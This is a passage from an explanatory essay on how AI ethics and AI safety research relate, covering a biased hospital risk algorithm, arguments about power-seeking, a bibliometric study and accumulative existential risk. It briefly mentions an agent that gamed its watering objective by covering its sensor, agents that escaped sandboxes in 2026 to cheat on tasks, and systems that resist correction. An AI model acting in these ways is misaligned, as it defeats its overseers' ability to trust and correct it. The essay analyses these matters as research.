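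These are three different corrections. In the simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the next pair were equally ill. That measures the size of the problem, but no working algorithm achieved this result. The second row compares two models the researchers trained themselves. For the third, the manufacturer checked the original finding on about 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%.

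The better target involved a trade-off. Patients in the new model's top 3% accounted for 14.8% of all active chronic illnesses, up from 10.5% with the cost model, but 12.1% of all spending, down from 16.5%. A hospital that mainly wanted to save money might have preferred the biased version. Engineers could change the target easily, but someone first had to decide whether the programme was meant to help patients or save money. Ethics researchers say a purely technical account leaves out this sort of question.

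Human oversight helped very little. Doctors had the final say, and 19.2% of the patients who entered the programme were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients whom the new model predicted to be sickest within each band of scores would have raised the figure to 26.9%. This is worrying for anyone who relies on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes, whether they study present harms or long-term risk.

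### Where the likeness to loss of control ends

The health-care algorithm couldn't act on its own, had no incentive to conceal its error, and didn't interfere when people changed its target. The researchers could also check its scores against independent medical records. Loss of control would require a system that kept pursuing its goal while people tried to correct it, and a biased risk score is not evidence that such a system will exist.

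Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains how much further the argument has to go. He separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help an AI system achieve almost any goal.
2. AI systems will therefore tend to seek power.
3. They will seek so much of it that, if they succeed, they will permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad argues that an AI system with several goals might want power without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He accepts that developers will sometimes set the wrong goal. One agent that was supposed to minimise the number of visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. But he argues that misalignment can be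 as minor as valuing green tea slightly too much, while a catastrophe requires a system that places far too little value on human control.

He thinks language models are less likely to make such crude mistakes because they understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked if it would give everyone tumours for research. It refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model could give the right answer, but it is weak evidence of how models behave, since the agents that escaped their sandboxes in 2026 broke rules their owners had given them.

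Thorstad's distinction between the second and third claims holds up better, since those agents broke out only to cheat on tasks. Still, he shows only that the leading arguments don't prove catastrophe likely, not that it is unlikely. His paper gives someone doing the expected-value calculation a reason to lower the first number, but nobody can say by how much.

### What safety and ethics papers have in common

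If a wrongly chosen target can cause both kinds of problem, the two communities would probably study some of the same things. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) looked for this overlap in 3,555 papers. The 1,775 ethics papers were everything FAccT and AIES had published since 2018. The 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection and from the work of 35 prominent laboratories and individual researchers, and included papers that had not been peer reviewed.

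One of the two researchers read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three risks and up to three remedies. He or she did this once with only the categories of the paper's own field, and again with the categories of both fields, so that an ethics paper about a typical safety problem would show up. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, then read the full texts of all but 19 papers. It scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. From these scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into four ways of handling the divide:

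| Approach | What it means | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Leaving the other field's concerns aside | 95.4% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Acknowledging the other field but working separately | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Working on shared problems while being open about disagreements | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Trying to discredit the other side | 32 |

The 95.4% figure for disengagement is less alarming than it sounds. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper gets the lowest engagement score simply for never mentioning the other field. An engineer who writes about noisy sensors without discussing racial justice hasn't necessarily refused to engage with ethics. The low rate of confrontation is more informative. Fewer than one paper in a hundred attacks the other side, which may surprise people who know the dispute from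 social media. Confrontation was more common in ethics papers, while coexistence and bridging were more common in safety papers, but these comparisons rest on only 163 papers.

The two fields do share problems, but usually for different reasons:

| Shared problem | Main concern in ethics papers | Main concern in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a model's decisions | Holding someone accountable when the model fails | Preventing the failure |
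| Unreliable benchmarks | Whether outcomes are fair | Whether the model is capable, robust and controllable |
| Data that changes after training | Whether the model stays fair | Whether it keeps performing well |
| Where training data comes from | Consent, ownership and abusive content | What the model memorises and how well it generalises |
| Weak governance | Liability and accountability | Technical reliability |

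Other topics belong almost entirely to one field. Ethics papers cover software that manages workers, environmental inequality, data collection without consent, and automated decisions that people have no way to appeal. Safety papers cover agents that tamper with their own rewards, systems that improve themselves, and collusion between AI agents. The methods differ too. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, a technique that did not appear in the ethics papers.

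Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured whether the fields were converging. They used a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

A similarity of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. Average similarity between the fields rose over the years, mainly because safety papers moved closer to the average ethics paper.

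This is consistent with the two communities increasingly studying the same systems, but it doesn't show that they now agree. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that researchers may sound more alike simply because they use the same AI tools to write. A paper about stereotypes and a paper about deception can also share the vocabulary of chatbots.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the communities work together on shared problems without having to merge or agree on philosophy. They accept that separate work preserves different ways of thinking, and that confrontation can be useful when a compromise would let companies look responsible without changing anything. It is sensible not to require agreement, because a team could have repaired the health-care algorithm without settling whether superintelligence will kill everyone.

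### Existential risk from smaller harms

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University who also works at Google DeepMind, had earlier proposed a closer connection between present harms and long-term risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to catastrophe. On the *decisive* route, a very powerful AI system causes a sudden disaster. On the *accumulative* route, smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Müller and Spielkamp's suggestion that rights violations could erode democracy describes a version of the accumulative route.

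Kasirzadeh illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made it hard to know what is true, governments watch everyone, criminals exploit badly secured household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of this ends civilisation, but then AI-driven cyberattacks cut the power on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots spread, and people who no longer trust official information won't cooperate. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

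An example with invented numbers illustrates the mechanism. Suppose there is a 1% chance of such an attack. If a healthy society would fail to recover from one attack in 10,000, the existential risk is one in a million. If a weakened society would fail to recover from one in 100, the risk is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher, although the attack is no more likely. In Bengio's formula, present harms would raise the risk by lowering P(D), the chance that existing defences hold.

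One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has survived. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. But the world recovered from COVID-19, partly because scientists in different countries could share what they learned. The pandemic is evidence that crises spread, but not that recovery would be impossible, which is harder to believe.

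Kasirzadeh also sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route is less plausible than the decisive one. That may be true, but nobody can estimate the likelihood of either well. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to simulate how such harms interact and find the thresholds at which they become dangerous. Until someone does, regulators can learn little from the scenario about what to measure.

Even if the idea is right, not every present harm is an existential risk, as Kasirzadeh acknowledges. The idea is a good reason to work on cybersecurity, misinformation and surveillance, but a weaker reason to fix software that misclassifies women's faces, which is unjust but unlikely to destabilize a government. Researchers who study discrimination may not want their work justified this way, because they think discrimination should be taken seriously whether or not it threatens humanity.

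### A proposal from risk management

Some scholars of AI ethics think governments and AI developers could borrow the methods companies already use to handle very different dangers at once. A chemical manufacturer, for example, has to prevent spills this year while preparing for future limits on its carbon emissions, and its managers don't usually treat either problem as a distraction from the other.

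A common tool is the *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other. Bias would go near the top for likelihood, with a lower impact than extinction. Runaway AI would have a low likelihood and the highest possible impact. Managers then choose one of four responses to each risk:

- **Tolerate it:** accept the risk, at least for now.
- **Treat it:** reduce the likelihood or the damage.
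- **Transfer it:** make someone else bear the cost, for example through insurance.
- **Terminate it:** stop the activity that causes the risk.

The pause letter called for temporarily stopping the activity that creates the risk, while most AI regulation allows the activity to continue and tries to reduce the risk. The response should be proportionate to the risk, and managers should plan for all the risks together. The aim is to avoid both overlooking a real danger and spending heavily on an imaginary one.

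The proposal would help people who agree on the goal but talk past each other, because they would have to say whether they disagree about likelihood, impact or cost. It would also let a government say that it has considered the risk of extinction and will tolerate it for now, which is more honest than ignoring it.

But a risk grid is too crude for this problem. A one-in-a-thousand risk and a one-in-a-billion risk could both be marked "unlikely", although the expected-value calculation depends on the difference. A company also has a board that can settle disputes, and it mostly manages risks to itself. An AI developer that tolerates a risk of extinction accepts it for everyone else, and a hospital that buys biased software in effect transfers the risk to its patients. Critics who see risk as a question of power would be right to ask who fills in the grid.

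### Conflicts that joint work can't remove

Measures such as independent audits, incident reports and legal liability reduce both present harms and long-term risk. Others reduce one but make the other worse.

**Open weights.** If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, study and change it. Outside researchers can then test it for bias without asking permission, and a small country can adapt it to its own language without depending on a foreign company. But anyone can also remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers connect open models with accountability, while safety papers study how people might misuse them. A government could require companies to let auditors examine closed models. That would solve much of the testing problem, but people who want independence from the companies still wouldn't have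 it.

**Concentrated power.** Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks call for central control, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation treaties, while accumulative risks call for many separate bodies that each monitor one part of society and share their findings. Kasirzadeh suggests using both, with central oversight only for the most advanced systems. This would limit the conflict to a few companies and regulators, but those are the ones whose power people fear most. In the 2040 scenario, a handful of companies control the best AI, and the richest 0.1% of people own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Strict licensing could contribute to that outcome if only the largest companies could meet the conditions.

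Training a model to obey people creates a similar conflict. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, studied *constitutional AI*, a method of training a model to follow written principles. Their results suggest that teaching a model to defer to human authority substantially lowers existential risk but makes it easier for a user to talk the model into other unsafe behaviour. A model that does as it is told may help a police force track protesters. Developers can try to teach it which orders to refuse, but each refusal gives it some independence from the people who are supposed to control it.

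A fixed budget can be worth splitting between problems, because the first few million dollars spent on a problem usually do more good than the last few. Suppose an agency has three grants to award. The first grant for work on loss of control would do 150 units of good, the second 70 and the third 10. For bias, the figures are 100, 60 and 20. Even though loss of control is the higher priority, the agency would do the most good by giving it two grants and bias one. A fourth grant should go to bias.

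Real agencies don't know these figures, and staff are harder to divide than money. If an agency has ten people who can test AI systems, and a hospital algorithm and an unreleased model each need all ten this month, one of the two tests will have to wait.
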